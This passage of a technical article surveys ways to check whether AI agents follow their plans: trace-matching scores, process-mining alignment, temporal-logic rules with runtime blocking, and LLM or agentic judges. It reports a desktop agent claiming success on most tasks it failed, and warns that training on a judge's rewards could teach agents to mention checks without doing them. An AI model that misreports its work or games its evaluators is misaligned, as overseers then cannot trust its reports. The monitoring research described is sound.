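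- *D*(*i*, *j* − 1), which ignores action *j*;
- *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1, which pairs the two, if action *j* fits step *i*.

A plan of *n* steps passes against a trace of *k* actions if *D*(*n*, *k*) = *n*.

A simpler method pairs each step in turn with the first later action that fits. Suppose the refund agent does everything except the lookup in the planned order, and looks up the order last (V, P, C, R, L). The simple method pairs the lookup with the final action, which leaves no actions for the three steps after it, so it finds only two pairs. Dynamic programming skips the lookup and finds four. The run fails under both methods, and they always give the same verdict when each action either fits a step or doesn't. Dynamic programming is more useful when counting how many steps stayed in order, or when some actions fit a step better than others.

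The refund example fails. At most three of its five steps can be matched in the right order, which is the same fraction as its POC. Either the skipped check or the swap alone would have made the agent fail, but the note alone would not have.

POC and the verifier can disagree when an agent repeats a step, because the verifier may use any occurrence of that step. The agent that looks briefly at the policy and then follows the plan passes the verifier, even though its POC is 4/5.

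The verifier's first stage can remove the step that matters most. For example, if the agent does the plan's eligibility check in its reasoning, the check has no corresponding action, so the verifier excludes it. An agent that verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy and pays would then pass, whether or not it had considered eligibility.

A step with a matching action may still have achieved nothing. Oota and colleagues designed the verifier to test the structure of the run, and they evaluate separately whether each action changed the environment. If an agent calls the eligibility tool and gets an error message, the verifier still counts the step as carried out.

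All-or-nothing scoring is also harder on long plans. If an agent had a 95% chance of carrying out each step in order, independently of the others, it would complete a five-step plan as written 77% of the time and a thirteen-step plan 51% of the time. A lower pass rate on long plans therefore doesn't show that the agent was less reliable at each step.

### The fraction of steps completed

A more lenient score is the number of completed steps divided by the number of planned steps. The refund agent completed four out of five, so it scores 0.8, the same as its PPC. The order of the steps and any extra actions don't affect the score, so an agent that completes every step but pays before checking still scores 1.

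Oota and colleagues use "adherence" both for this fraction, which they report for agents whose software dispatches the steps, and for an LLM judge's rating from 0 to 3. The verifier's verdicts come from separate runs, in which an ordinary agent loop received the plan as context. When software dispatches the steps, the researchers take the order from its log instead of running the verifier. A high completion figure from one system and a low pass rate from the other therefore describe different behaviour.

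How an evaluator averages the fractions can also change the result. If one run completes 2 of 2 steps and another completes 5 of 10, the two fractions average 0.75, but the runs together completed 7 of 12 steps, or 0.58. The difference was small in the ALFWorld results. With hierarchical plans, which divide the task into sub-goals, DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 10.4 out of 13.1 steps, or about 80%. The reported adherence was 81%, probably because that figure averages the fractions from each run.

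Neither the fraction nor the verifier suits a plan that offers alternatives. In ALFWorld, a search plan might have one path for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato in the fridge doesn't need the second path, but a score over all the listed steps would count that path as omitted. Oota and colleagues therefore treat order as not applicable to the competing candidates in a search plan.

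### Comparing position by position

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of metrics and benchmarks for agents, give a stricter formula, which they credit to an earlier survey. It compares the first action with the first step, the second action with the second step, and so on:

adherence = (number of positions *j* where *a*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ) / min(*T*, *M*),

where *a*ⱼ is the action and *p*ⱼ the planned step at position *j*, *T* is the number of actions, *M* is the number of planned steps, and the count stops at the end of the shorter sequence.

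The refund agent's trace matches the plan only at the first and last positions, so it scores 2/5, or 0.4. If the agent had written its note first and then followed the plan, every step would have been one place late and the score would have been 0. If it had verified the customer and then stopped, it would have scored 1, because the shorter sequence would have had only one position, and that position matched.

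The table compares the four methods on several versions of the refund run.

| Trace | Deviation | PC | Fraction completed | Verifier | Position by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V P L N R | The running example | 0.74 | 0.80 | Fail | 0.40 |
| V P L C R | Lookup and policy swapped | 0.93 | 1.00 | Fail | 0.60 |
| R V L P C | Refund paid before anything else | 0.93 | 1.00 | Fail | 0 |
| V L P R | Eligibility check skipped | 0.86 | 0.80 | Fail | 0.75 |
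| N V L P C R | Note written first | 0.94 | 1.00 | Pass | 0 |
| V L P C R R | Refund paid twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass | 1.00 |
| V | Stopped after verifying the customer | 0.34 | 0.20 | Fail | 1.00 |

The positional formula suits a fixed protocol with exactly one action per step, where a shift of one place is itself an error. Few agent plans are like that. If a programming agent read three files during a single navigation step, its later actions would no longer line up with the plan's steps.

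For comparing repeated runs of one task, the same survey lists the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer sequence, which is less affected by shifts. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. If an evaluator applied this measure to a plan and a trace, the note at the start would count as one insertion out of six places, and the running example would need three edits out of five.

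The survey's verbal definition of plan adherence doesn't match its formula. Lassiter and Bent describe adherence as the probability that a sequence of actions will complete the task, but the formula doesn't measure success. If the customer was entitled to the refund, the agent in the running example completed its task with a score of 0.4. Someone relying on the verbal definition could easily misread that score as a 40% chance of success.

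None of the four methods detects the second payment in the table. Lassiter and Bent list a separate score, the loop rate, which is one minus the ratio of distinct actions to total actions. For the agent that pays twice, it is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. The loop rate is the same whether the second payment was a mistake or a sensible retry after an error, but what the agent wrote beforehand can help show which it was.

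### Announcing a change and repeating the action

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) present *CURA*, a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer through its windows and menus. One of its checks looks for what they call a say-do gap, in which the agent announces a new approach and then repeats what it was already doing.

The check requires the agent's reasoning to match one of sixteen search patterns for phrases such as "different approach", "not working" or "going in circles". The accompanying action must also have the same signature as one of the previous three actions. A signature is a simplified description of an action, so two actions can match without being identical.

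CURA's check works without a plan. When an agent writes "I'll try a different approach," it abandons the old plan without supplying a new one, so PPC and the structure verifier have nothing definite to compare its actions with. CURA requires only that the next action differ from the last few. It would flag nothing in the running example, because the agent neither announces a change nor repeats itself. It would flag the repeated call if the order lookup returned an error and the agent wrote "This isn't working, I'll try a different approach," then called the lookup again with the same order number.

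Like the phrase search in Wang's poker study, the patterns can match a sentence that doesn't have the intended meaning. For example, an agent that writes "The server is not working yet, so I'll wait and try again" is reporting a problem but also announcing a repeat, so if it then repeats its action, it has done what it said. The check can also miss a real gap, such as when an agent returns to a failed action from four steps earlier or announces a new approach in words that none of the patterns cover. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that these features depend on language and style.

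The monitor was tested on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The agent failed 71 of them but claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its final reports gave little warning. Phrases about changing course appeared in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones, averaging 25.6 per failed run and 3.5 per successful run. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which explains only part of that difference.

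The say-do gap added little to the prediction of failure, at least when combined with two other signals. Kumar and colleagues scored each set of signals by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The length of the run and the amount of text the agent generated together gave 0.794. Adding the rate of say-do gaps, the rate of phrases about changing course and the use of the Escape key raised this only to 0.797.

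That result concerns predicting failed tasks, but an agent can follow its plan and still fail. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan assumed the wrong formatting, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99. A say-do check should not flag such a case. To find out how well the check detects departures from what the agent said it would do, someone would have to read the flagged actions and judge whether the agent had said it would do something else.

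## Comparing a trace with a process model or a set of rules

Businesses compared plans with records long before language-model agents existed. A company prescribes how staff should handle an order, its software logs what they did, and an analyst looks for differences. This is conformance checking, a branch of process mining, the study of how organisations work using their software logs. In *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025) describe three main techniques: testing a trace against rules, replaying it on a diagram of the process, and aligning it with the closest sequence of steps the process permits. They call alignment the state of the art.

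### Aligning a trace with a plan

To build an alignment, a program works through the trace and the plan side by side. At each point it makes one of three moves:

- A matched move advances both, because the next action carries out the next step.
- A trace-only move passes over an action that the plan doesn't have at that point.
- A model-only move passes over a plan step that the trace doesn't have at that point.

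A matched move costs nothing. In the simplest scheme, every other move costs 1, and the program looks for the alignment with the lowest total. In the refund example, the plan is V, L, P, C, R and the trace is V, P, L, N, R, with an unplanned note (N) and no eligibility check (C). The best alignment costs 4:

| Trace | V | P | L | – | N | – | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | V | – | L | P | – | C | R |
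| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The misplaced policy step counts twice, once where the agent did it and once where the plan had it. The note and the missing check count once each.

Fitness turns this cost into a score between 0 and 1. Vitale, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction*, define it as

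fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost of the worst alignment).

The worst alignment matches nothing, so here it has five trace-only moves and five model-only moves, for a total of 10. The fitness of the refund run is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

Another alignment with the same score matches the policy step and treats the order lookup as the misplaced one. When two steps are swapped, a developer therefore shouldn't rely much on which one the program reports as misplaced.

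Different deviations can have different costs. Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025), in *Federated Conformance Checking*, note that skipping a payment may be more serious than sending too many letters. If leaving out the eligibility check cost 6 instead of 1, the best alignment would cost 9 and the worst 15, and fitness would fall to 0.4.

### What a process model can express

A list permits only one sequence of steps, but a process model can permit many, because it can contain choices, loops and steps that may happen in any order (process modellers call these parallel). The shop's model could have the agent verify the customer, then look up the order and read the policy, whichever comes first, then check eligibility, and finally issue or refuse the refund. A loop could let the agent repeat the lookup when the database returns an error.

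Under this model, the permitted sequence closest to the refund trace is V, P, L, C, R. The swap no longer counts as a deviation, which leaves the note and the missing check, so there are 2 deviations out of a possible 10 and fitness is 0.8. An agent that checks eligibility and correctly refuses the refund gets a perfect score, whereas it would have lost marks against the five-step list for not paying.

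This flexibility makes alignments harder to compute. For a list, the program can use the dynamic programming described for the structure verifier, where the work grows only with the product of the two lengths. But ten steps in any order allow more than 3.6 million sequences, so the program needs a way to avoid trying them all.

*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) shows how hard it is to find the best alignment for different kinds of process model. Many analysts draw processes as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as steps occur. The problem is PSPACE-complete even for nets in which no place ever holds more than one token. For process trees, which build a process from nested blocks, it is NP-complete. Under the usual assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case of either problem quickly. But there is a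 fast algorithm for process trees in which each activity appears only once. The refund model is one of these, and most agent plans are probably short enough for the computation to be manageable anyway.

Getting a good model is likely to be the bigger obstacle. Rehse and colleagues write that few businesses use conformance checking, partly because it depends on process models that may not be available. A poor model also makes fitness hard to interpret, because a low score can reflect a fault in the model rather than in the run. In a plot by Vitale and colleagues, many normal traces score below 0.75 against the reference model.

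The comparison also requires matching the agent's actions with the activities in the model. *PSPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate smartphones, uses a language model to compare each trace with a graph of the task. On 100 traces from shopping, dining, navigation and travel tasks, the language model was 93% accurate against human labels. Any matching error carries over into the score, even though the score looks exact.

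*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) applies alignments to language models' mathematical reasoning, which it divides into 20 kinds of activity. It derives a process model from each piece of generated reasoning and aligns that model with a reference trace. This measures how closely the generated reasoning resembles the reference, not whether an agent followed its own plan.

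### Rules in temporal logic

A shop may require only that nobody pays before checking, and a set of rules can express that requirement without specifying the rest of the sequence. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for such rules, based on linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic.

In AgentLTL, an event is a tool call, recorded with the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the trace. Simple predicates test whether a call occurred, how often, with which arguments, or before which other call. Temporal operators combine these tests. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually", so

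G(search → F cite)

means that the agent eventually cites something after every search. The paper's appendix complicates this by evaluating the built-in predicates over the whole trace rather than at one position. Taken literally, the rule would then also pass an agent that cited first and searched afterwards. The order rules in the benchmark avoid the problem because they compare positions directly.

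Quantifiers apply a rule to every item in a set of data. Suppose the refund agent checks one order and then refunds three. A score that looks for the step "check eligibility" finds it. The rule

∀*x* ∈ *D*. CalledWith(check, {order: *x*}),

where *D* contains the number of every refunded order, fails unless the agent called the eligibility tool for each of them. To test it, the program collects the order numbers from the trace, substitutes them one at a time and requires every resulting test to pass.

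Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Four rules for the refund agent could require V, L, P and C each to come before R. The agent breaks only the rule about C, the eligibility rule. With equal weights, it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the eligibility rule has a weight of 6 and the others 1 each, it scores 1 − 6/9 = 0.33.

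The table compares these scores with fitness against the original five-step list, with every mismatch costing 1.

| Trace | What happened | Fitness | Rules, equal weights | Rules, eligibility weighs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V P L N R | The running example | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| V P L C R | Lookup and policy swapped | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R V L P C | Refund paid before anything else | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
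| V L P R | Eligibility check skipped | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| V L P C R R | Refund paid twice | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| V L P C | Refund refused after the check | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike fitness, the rules distinguish a harmless swap from paying first. They miss the second payment because no rule limits the number of refunds, but a rule using AgentLTL's predicate for counting calls would catch it.

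In the last row, the agent did everything right and scored zero. AgentLTL's "before" test is false if either call is absent, so an agent that never pays fails all four rules. The author of the rules can fix this by writing "either there was no refund, or the check came before it":

¬Called(R) ∨ Before(C, R).

With all four rules rewritten in this way, the correct refusal scores 1. An agent that does nothing also scores 1, because a rule about refunds can't fail in a run that has no refund.

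Elkoussy and Perez ran into the same difficulty in a test on 16 Python code repositories. They asked models where a function or class was defined, and required every file, function or other identifier in the answer to appear in material the agent had read. When they told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from what it had read or admit that it didn't know, the share of runs that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the increase came from refusals, which contain no identifiers to check, and only 3.4% of runs both passed and gave the right answer.

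A program that applies fixed rules to a fixed trace always gives the same verdict, and it can list the rules that failed. That list is more informative than the score, because the number of rules affects the score as much as their weights do. If the shop added six equally weighted rules that every agent passes, the score in the running example would rise from 0.75 to 0.9 even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

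### Which rules agents break

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, which they call templates. The templates involve loops, branches and lists of items to process, at five levels of difficulty. The prompt spells out the procedure, so it is an instructed plan. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names such as "tool_a", which don't indicate when to use them. For each task, a program carries out the procedure, records the correct answer and a reference trace of 2 to 50 calls, and generates the rules from that trace. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings, one without enforcement and two with it.

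The rules fall into six layers. The table gives the weight of a rule in each layer and the range of the seven models' pass rates without enforcement.

| Layer | Requirement | Weight | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Take the right branch and avoid the wrong one | 2.0 | 65–100% |
| L2 | Use the arguments given in the prompt | 1.5 | 74–100% |
| L3 | Make all the calls in the right overall order | 4.0 | 11–69% |
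| L4 | Keep particular pairs of calls in order | 3.0 | 14–81% |
| L5 | Make the right number of calls | 3.0 | 86–98% |
| L6 | Use exactly the right arguments, including computed ones | 1.0 | 68–100% |

L3 had the lowest pass rate for every model, partly because it is an all-or-nothing test, like the structure verifier, and one missing call among fifty is enough to fail it. L4's rules failed less often than L3's and each weighs less, yet L4 accounted for 55 to 77% of the weight that models lost. L4 must therefore contain many more rules, so the number of rules again acts as a weight.

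Calling tools out of order did not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the L3 checks. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that many ordering failures are shortcuts, in which a model sends several calls at once. The tools always return the same result for the same input, so swapping two independent calls can't change the answer. A different order may still violate rules generated from a single reference trace. Counting these violations is a fair way to measure how well a model follows the prompt, but a poor way to judge whether its departures did any harm.

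Conversely, Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance score, 0.87, but was right only 43% of the time. Across the 84 combinations of model and template, the correlation between compliance and accuracy was 0.60.

### Enforcing the rules during a run

AgentLTL can also test a call before the tool executes it, but only against rules that can fail partway through a run. A program can block a refund if the agent hasn't done a check first, but it can't detect a violation of "eventually send a receipt" until the run is over.

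In the block-and-warn setting, the program blocks a call that breaks a rule and sends the model a warning. If the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, the program lets it through. The soft-block setting doesn't allow this override and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, block-and-warn | Accuracy, no enforcement | Accuracy, block-and-warn |
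|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 99% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 43% | 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 83% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 51% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 94% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 33% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 56% | 79% |

In Elkoussy and Perez's results, block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered accuracy for five. This contradicts their statement that it helps most models on both measures. Average accuracy still rose by about two percentage points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Soft-block lowered accuracy for all seven models.

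DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate on L3 rose from 15% to 66% under block-and-warn, but its accuracy fell by 23 points. Better order apparently didn't help it find the answer, and the interruptions may have hindered it. Elkoussy and Perez admit that they can't yet explain when enforcement helps, and they warn that stopping an agent partway through a real transaction can itself cause harm. In the refund example, the shop might have closed the customer's case before the program blocked the payment.

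Training on the score had a more uniform effect. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward weighted half on compliance, a quarter on the correct answer and a quarter on similarity to the reference trace. On the full benchmark, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its accuracy from 13% to 57%. Because the reward also counted correct answers, the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to the rules alone.

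### Turning plain language into rules

The benchmark's rules took little effort to write because a program could generate them from a reference trace, but a shop has no reference trace for each new customer. Elkoussy and Perez expect domain experts to write the rules in real use but did not study how well people do this. The experts would also have to choose the weights. Declared plans would require new rules for every run, which nobody could write by hand.

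A language model could translate the plan into logic, but current models often get the meaning wrong. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,475 LTL formulas, each with four English descriptions. A program checked whether the model's formula was true of exactly the same traces as the original. With only an instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 68% of descriptions and GPT-5.5 on 63%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised these figures to 69% and 67%.

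Success fell as the formulas became more complex. A random generator produced the formulas, and some were far more complex than "check before you pay", so a model might do better on a typical plan. On a smaller set of 42 formula patterns from an earlier benchmark, Opus reached 69 to 76% and GPT-5.5 74%. Earlier work had reported 95 to 100% on that benchmark, so the result depends on how researchers run the test. The figures for the large set may also overstate the models' success. Bayat and colleagues reviewed only the descriptions that every model had mistranslated and reworded them where necessary, which raised the average success rate by about ten points.

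A formula can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) built a translator that checks whether each formula could be true of some trace and false of another. 86% of its outputs passed this check, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference formula. The translator is based on Flan-T5-XL, an older and much smaller model than those Bayat and colleagues tested, so the gap between 86% and 28% is more informative than the 28% alone.

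To translate "make sure the order qualifies" for an agent, a model must work out the logical structure and also which tool call, with which arguments, would count as making sure. Bayat and colleagues tested only the logical structure, because they used placeholders such as "prop_1" instead of real events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) identifies the lack of accurate methods for matching phrases to events as a weakness of existing translators.

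Basic temporal logic can't express some requirements because it has no arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false positives over a moving window. A rule such as "skip the check in at most 1% of the last thousand refunds" also needs a more expressive language.

Bayat and colleagues reduce the risk of mistranslation by using fixed templates to turn each formula back into English, which the user is asked to confirm. A shop owner who reads "there was a refund, and the eligibility check came before it" might notice that the rule would fail an agent that rightly refused a refund. The owner is less likely to think of an exception that the sentence doesn't mention, such as a policy that waives the check for orders under £10. AgentLTL fixes its rules before the run starts, so an agent that correctly applied a waiver it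 found would still get a lower score.

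## What the judge can see and how independent it is

Unlike a fixed rule, an LLM judge can allow for a waiver that the agent found during the run, but only if the evaluator shows it the policy. The evaluator has to decide how much of the run to show the judge and how separate the judge should be from the agent.

### From the final reply to live access

The narrowest input a judge can get is the agent's final reply. In the refund example, this might be "Your refund is on its way." A judge with only the plan and that reply can't tell whether the agent checked eligibility. A judge that sees more of what the agent did could detect more kinds of deviation, though it may still overlook them.

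| The judge sees the plan and | It can detect | It still misses |
|---|---|---|
| The final reply | Missing deliverables and departures the agent admits | Skipped, swapped or added steps that the reply doesn't mention |
| Actions and results | Omitted, reordered, added and unfinished steps, and steps that returned an error | Steps the agent did in its reasoning, and revisions it announced there |
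| Actions, results and reasoning | Also unannounced replanning, and the purpose of many substitutions | Actions missing from the log, and effects that no result reports |
| All of these, with live access to files and data | Also steps that appear complete in the log but had no effect | Actions that the log omits and that left no lasting change |

The judge needs to see the results of the agent's actions as well as the actions themselves. A list of actions might include a call to the eligibility tool, but it wouldn't show that the tool had returned "order not found".

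Seeing the agent's reasoning helps the judge assess the £10 waiver, because the agent may have explained there why it dropped the check. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a judge may count a step as done because the agent wrote about doing it. Oota and colleagues therefore tell their adherence judge to look for concrete actions or observations behind each completed step. Under that rule, an eligibility check done only in the agent's reasoning might get no credit, so a developer who wants it to count should make it a tool call.

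Live access mainly adds information about the effects of the agent's actions. The shop's database might look the same whether the agent checked before or after paying, so the judge would still need the trace to establish the order.

### Claims and tool output

Suppose a programming agent's plan ends with running the tests, and its trace contains the message "All tests passed." The model wrote that message, as it wrote its plan and its guesses. It may have run only some of the tests, misread the output, or edited the code again afterwards.

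The test program's output is better evidence. Ordinary software produced it, it usually lists the failures, and its position in the trace shows whether any edits came later. Rerunning the tests on the final files is an even better check of whether the code works, but it doesn't show that the agent ran them. A badly written test can also pass when the code is wrong, so even real output has limits as evidence.

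An agent's claim of success can be almost worthless as evidence. The desktop agent that Kumar and colleagues monitored claimed success on most of the tasks it failed. A judge that reads an agent's account of its own work may be swayed by it, even if it is inaccurate.

### Judges that run their own checks

An agent-as-a-judge is an evaluator that carries out checks before it decides. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, contrast it with an ordinary LLM judge, which computes

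*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the trace or other material under evaluation, *C* is the context the evaluator supplies, such as a scoring guide, and *ŷ* is the verdict. If the decisive evidence is in neither *x* nor *C*, the judge has to guess.

The agentic version works in a loop:

1. The judge starts with a state *s*₀, which contains *x* and any context.
2. It carries out a check *a*ₜ, such as opening a file, and receives a result *o*ₜ.
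3. It updates its state: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *u*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ).
4. When it stops, at time *T*, it derives the verdict from everything it has found: *ŷ* = *g*(*s*_T).

In an agent-as-a-judge, the developer can fix the checks in advance or let the judge choose each one based on earlier results. At least one check must obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reassess a judgement using another check's findings. This definition excludes three copies of a model that are assigned different roles but only vote on the same trace.

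For the refund agent, such a judge could query the payment system to confirm that the customer received exactly one refund. It could also look up the order and test its eligibility, but that wouldn't show whether the agent had done so. If the order qualified, the judge might overlook the agent's missing check. An evaluator who wants an adherence score should have the judge verify the effects of the agent's steps rather than perform the missing steps itself.

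Extra checks don't always improve judgement. The survey by You and colleagues compares five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning judges on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two fixed answers. On RM-Bench, the best agentic judge scored 83.7 out of 100, but the other four scored between 50.2 and 66.9, below all three ordinary judges (70.4 to 73.9). On JudgeBench, the best ordinary judge scored 67.7 and the best agentic judge 66.7. The judges used different underlying models, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the checks. A judge also has less reason to look for outside evidence when comparing fixed answers than when assessing a trace whose effects are recorded in a database.

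### The effect of access in AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on such traces. It has 155 tasks and 516 traces. The tasks involve searching the web, working with files and databases, and editing slides, documents and spreadsheets. Labels record whether the agent succeeded, and in the search tasks each item of the answer has its own label. Most labels come from human annotators or from scripts that the researchers checked by hand, but for nine search tasks the labels come from a majority vote of six language models.

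The researchers had the same model judge the traces with and without tools. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions in a separate copy of the environment, where the judge could open files, run queries or click through a document. For the search tasks, the judge had a web browser. Replaying actions requires a safe copy because, for example, replaying a refund on the live payment system would pay the customer twice.

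The scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the share of the runs the judge passed that had really succeeded and the share of successful runs that it passed.

| Judge | F1 without access | F1 with access | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 12.9 |

These averages weight seven kinds of task equally, so the 24 Word traces count as much as the 156 traces from one kind of search. Weighting by the number of traces would reduce GPT-5 mini's gain to about 9.5 points and raise DeepSeek's to about 13.7. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on database tasks.

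Using a stronger model as the judge can help as much as giving a weaker one tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, above GPT-5 mini with them, which contradicts the paper's claim that judges with tools consistently beat the leading models without them. In a smaller test of four more models on three kinds of task, tools raised the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

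Some of the gain may come from better records rather than live access. The PowerPoint trace printed in the paper gives the coordinates of each click and the file name of each screenshot, but doesn't describe the screen. The judge with access could inspect the live document and look up what was on the screen after each recorded step. If the other judge saw only the trace as printed, a fuller log might have closed part of the gap more simply.

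F1 also doesn't show how many failed runs a judge passes. On file tasks, DeepSeek passed 50% of failed runs when it had no access and 49% when it did. Its F1 score rose because the share of successful runs it wrongly rejected fell from 30% to 9%. On database tasks, it still passed 57% of failed runs with access, down from 70% without. Access helped GPT-5 mini much more on spreadsheet tasks, where the share of failed runs it passed fell from 37% to 9%.

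Many of the remaining errors came after the judge had found the evidence. When Shi and colleagues classified DeepSeek's mistakes on file tasks, about 56% were misreadings of a tool's output and 37% were wrong conclusions from correct evidence. In one case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The judge confirmed that one copy of each pair remained outside the folder and considered an interpretation of the task that made this a failure, but accepted the agent's interpretation as "defensible". In another case, the judge wrote that the required file didn't exist but recorded a pass.

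The paper gives no price or running time for either kind of judge, but describes the cost of agentic judging as "substantially higher". For budget reasons, the researchers included only two models with access in their main comparison. Each office trace needed its own cloud machine. Allowing more rounds of interaction raised scores, with the largest gains when the limit was low. More reasoning raised scores less reliably. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at its low setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

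AJ-Bench provides little evidence about plan adherence because its labels record task success. In the office tasks, the judge's instructions are to assess what the agent accomplished rather than how, and to disregard errors the agent later corrected.

### Four meanings of independence

Giving a judge more evidence doesn't make it independent of the agent. An evaluation can be independent in four ways:

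- Different model. The judge is not the model that ran the agent, so it can't favour its own work.
- Separate calls. The judge scores each quality in a separate call, so its opinion of the plan is less likely to colour its rating of how well the agent followed it.
- Hidden outcome. A judge rating the plan doesn't learn how the run ended, and so can't mark down a sensible plan because the agent was unlucky.
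- No stake. The people who choose and instruct the judge don't benefit from a particular score.

An evaluation can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The refund agent's supplier might use another company's model as the judge, make separate calls and hide the outcome from it, but then try five judge prompts and publish the most favorable result.

Oota and colleagues ran their agents on DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4. Gemma judged the DeepSeek and Qwen runs in ALFWorld, and DeepSeek judged the Gemma runs, so no model scored its own runs. The judge rated plan quality and adherence in separate calls and scored every task instead of a sample.

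For plan quality, the judge received only the goal, the available tools and the initial plan. Its instructions also prohibited using the agent's actions, errors, later revisions or final answer.

An adherence judge needs the trace, so the outcome is harder to hide from it. The adherence prompt therefore includes an instruction not to assume that a step was completed just because the task succeeded. This is less reliable than withholding the outcome, because the judge may not follow the instruction. For the refund agent, the evaluator could at least remove any later message about whether the customer was entitled to the refund.

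The study doesn't pool scores from its two judges, because they may use the 0 to 3 scale differently. If Gemma gave DeepSeek's plans an average of 2.8 and DeepSeek gave Gemma's plans 2.5, DeepSeek might have written better plans or might be a stricter judge. Having both judges score the Qwen runs, which neither produced, would help separate the two explanations. A fourth model could also judge all three agents, although it might favour one style of plan over another.

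The survey by You and colleagues warns that when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, training can reinforce the judge's systematic errors. If a judge tends to accept a mention of a check as proof of it, training may teach the agent to mention checks whether or not it does them. The agent would then score well with that judge even if it hadn't improved, so the developer would need a different judge, or people, to find out whether it had.

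### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. It is hard to measure because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a judge that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right.

One way to allow for this is to compare different judges' rankings of the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than its peers did. All eight favoured themselves, including two Qwen models whose answers ranked last overall. Peers' rankings are an imperfect standard, but it is unlikely that all eight models were right to rank themselves higher than their peers did.

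LLM judges don't always favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 showed no clear bias. On a scale where zero means no bias, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229. A developer therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a standard amount from the score each model gives its own output.

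Breaking the judgement into specific criteria doesn't remove self-preference bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the bias as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. The bias grew with output length on that benchmark and on a medical one. Agent traces are often far longer than single answers, so the bias could be larger for them, though these results don't show that it is.

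Removing the model's name from a trace is a sensible precaution, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an output as the judge's own or another model's biases the verdict. But hiding the name may not be enough. Knowledge of the author's identity did not explain the preference in the medical study, and a judge may recognise its own style.

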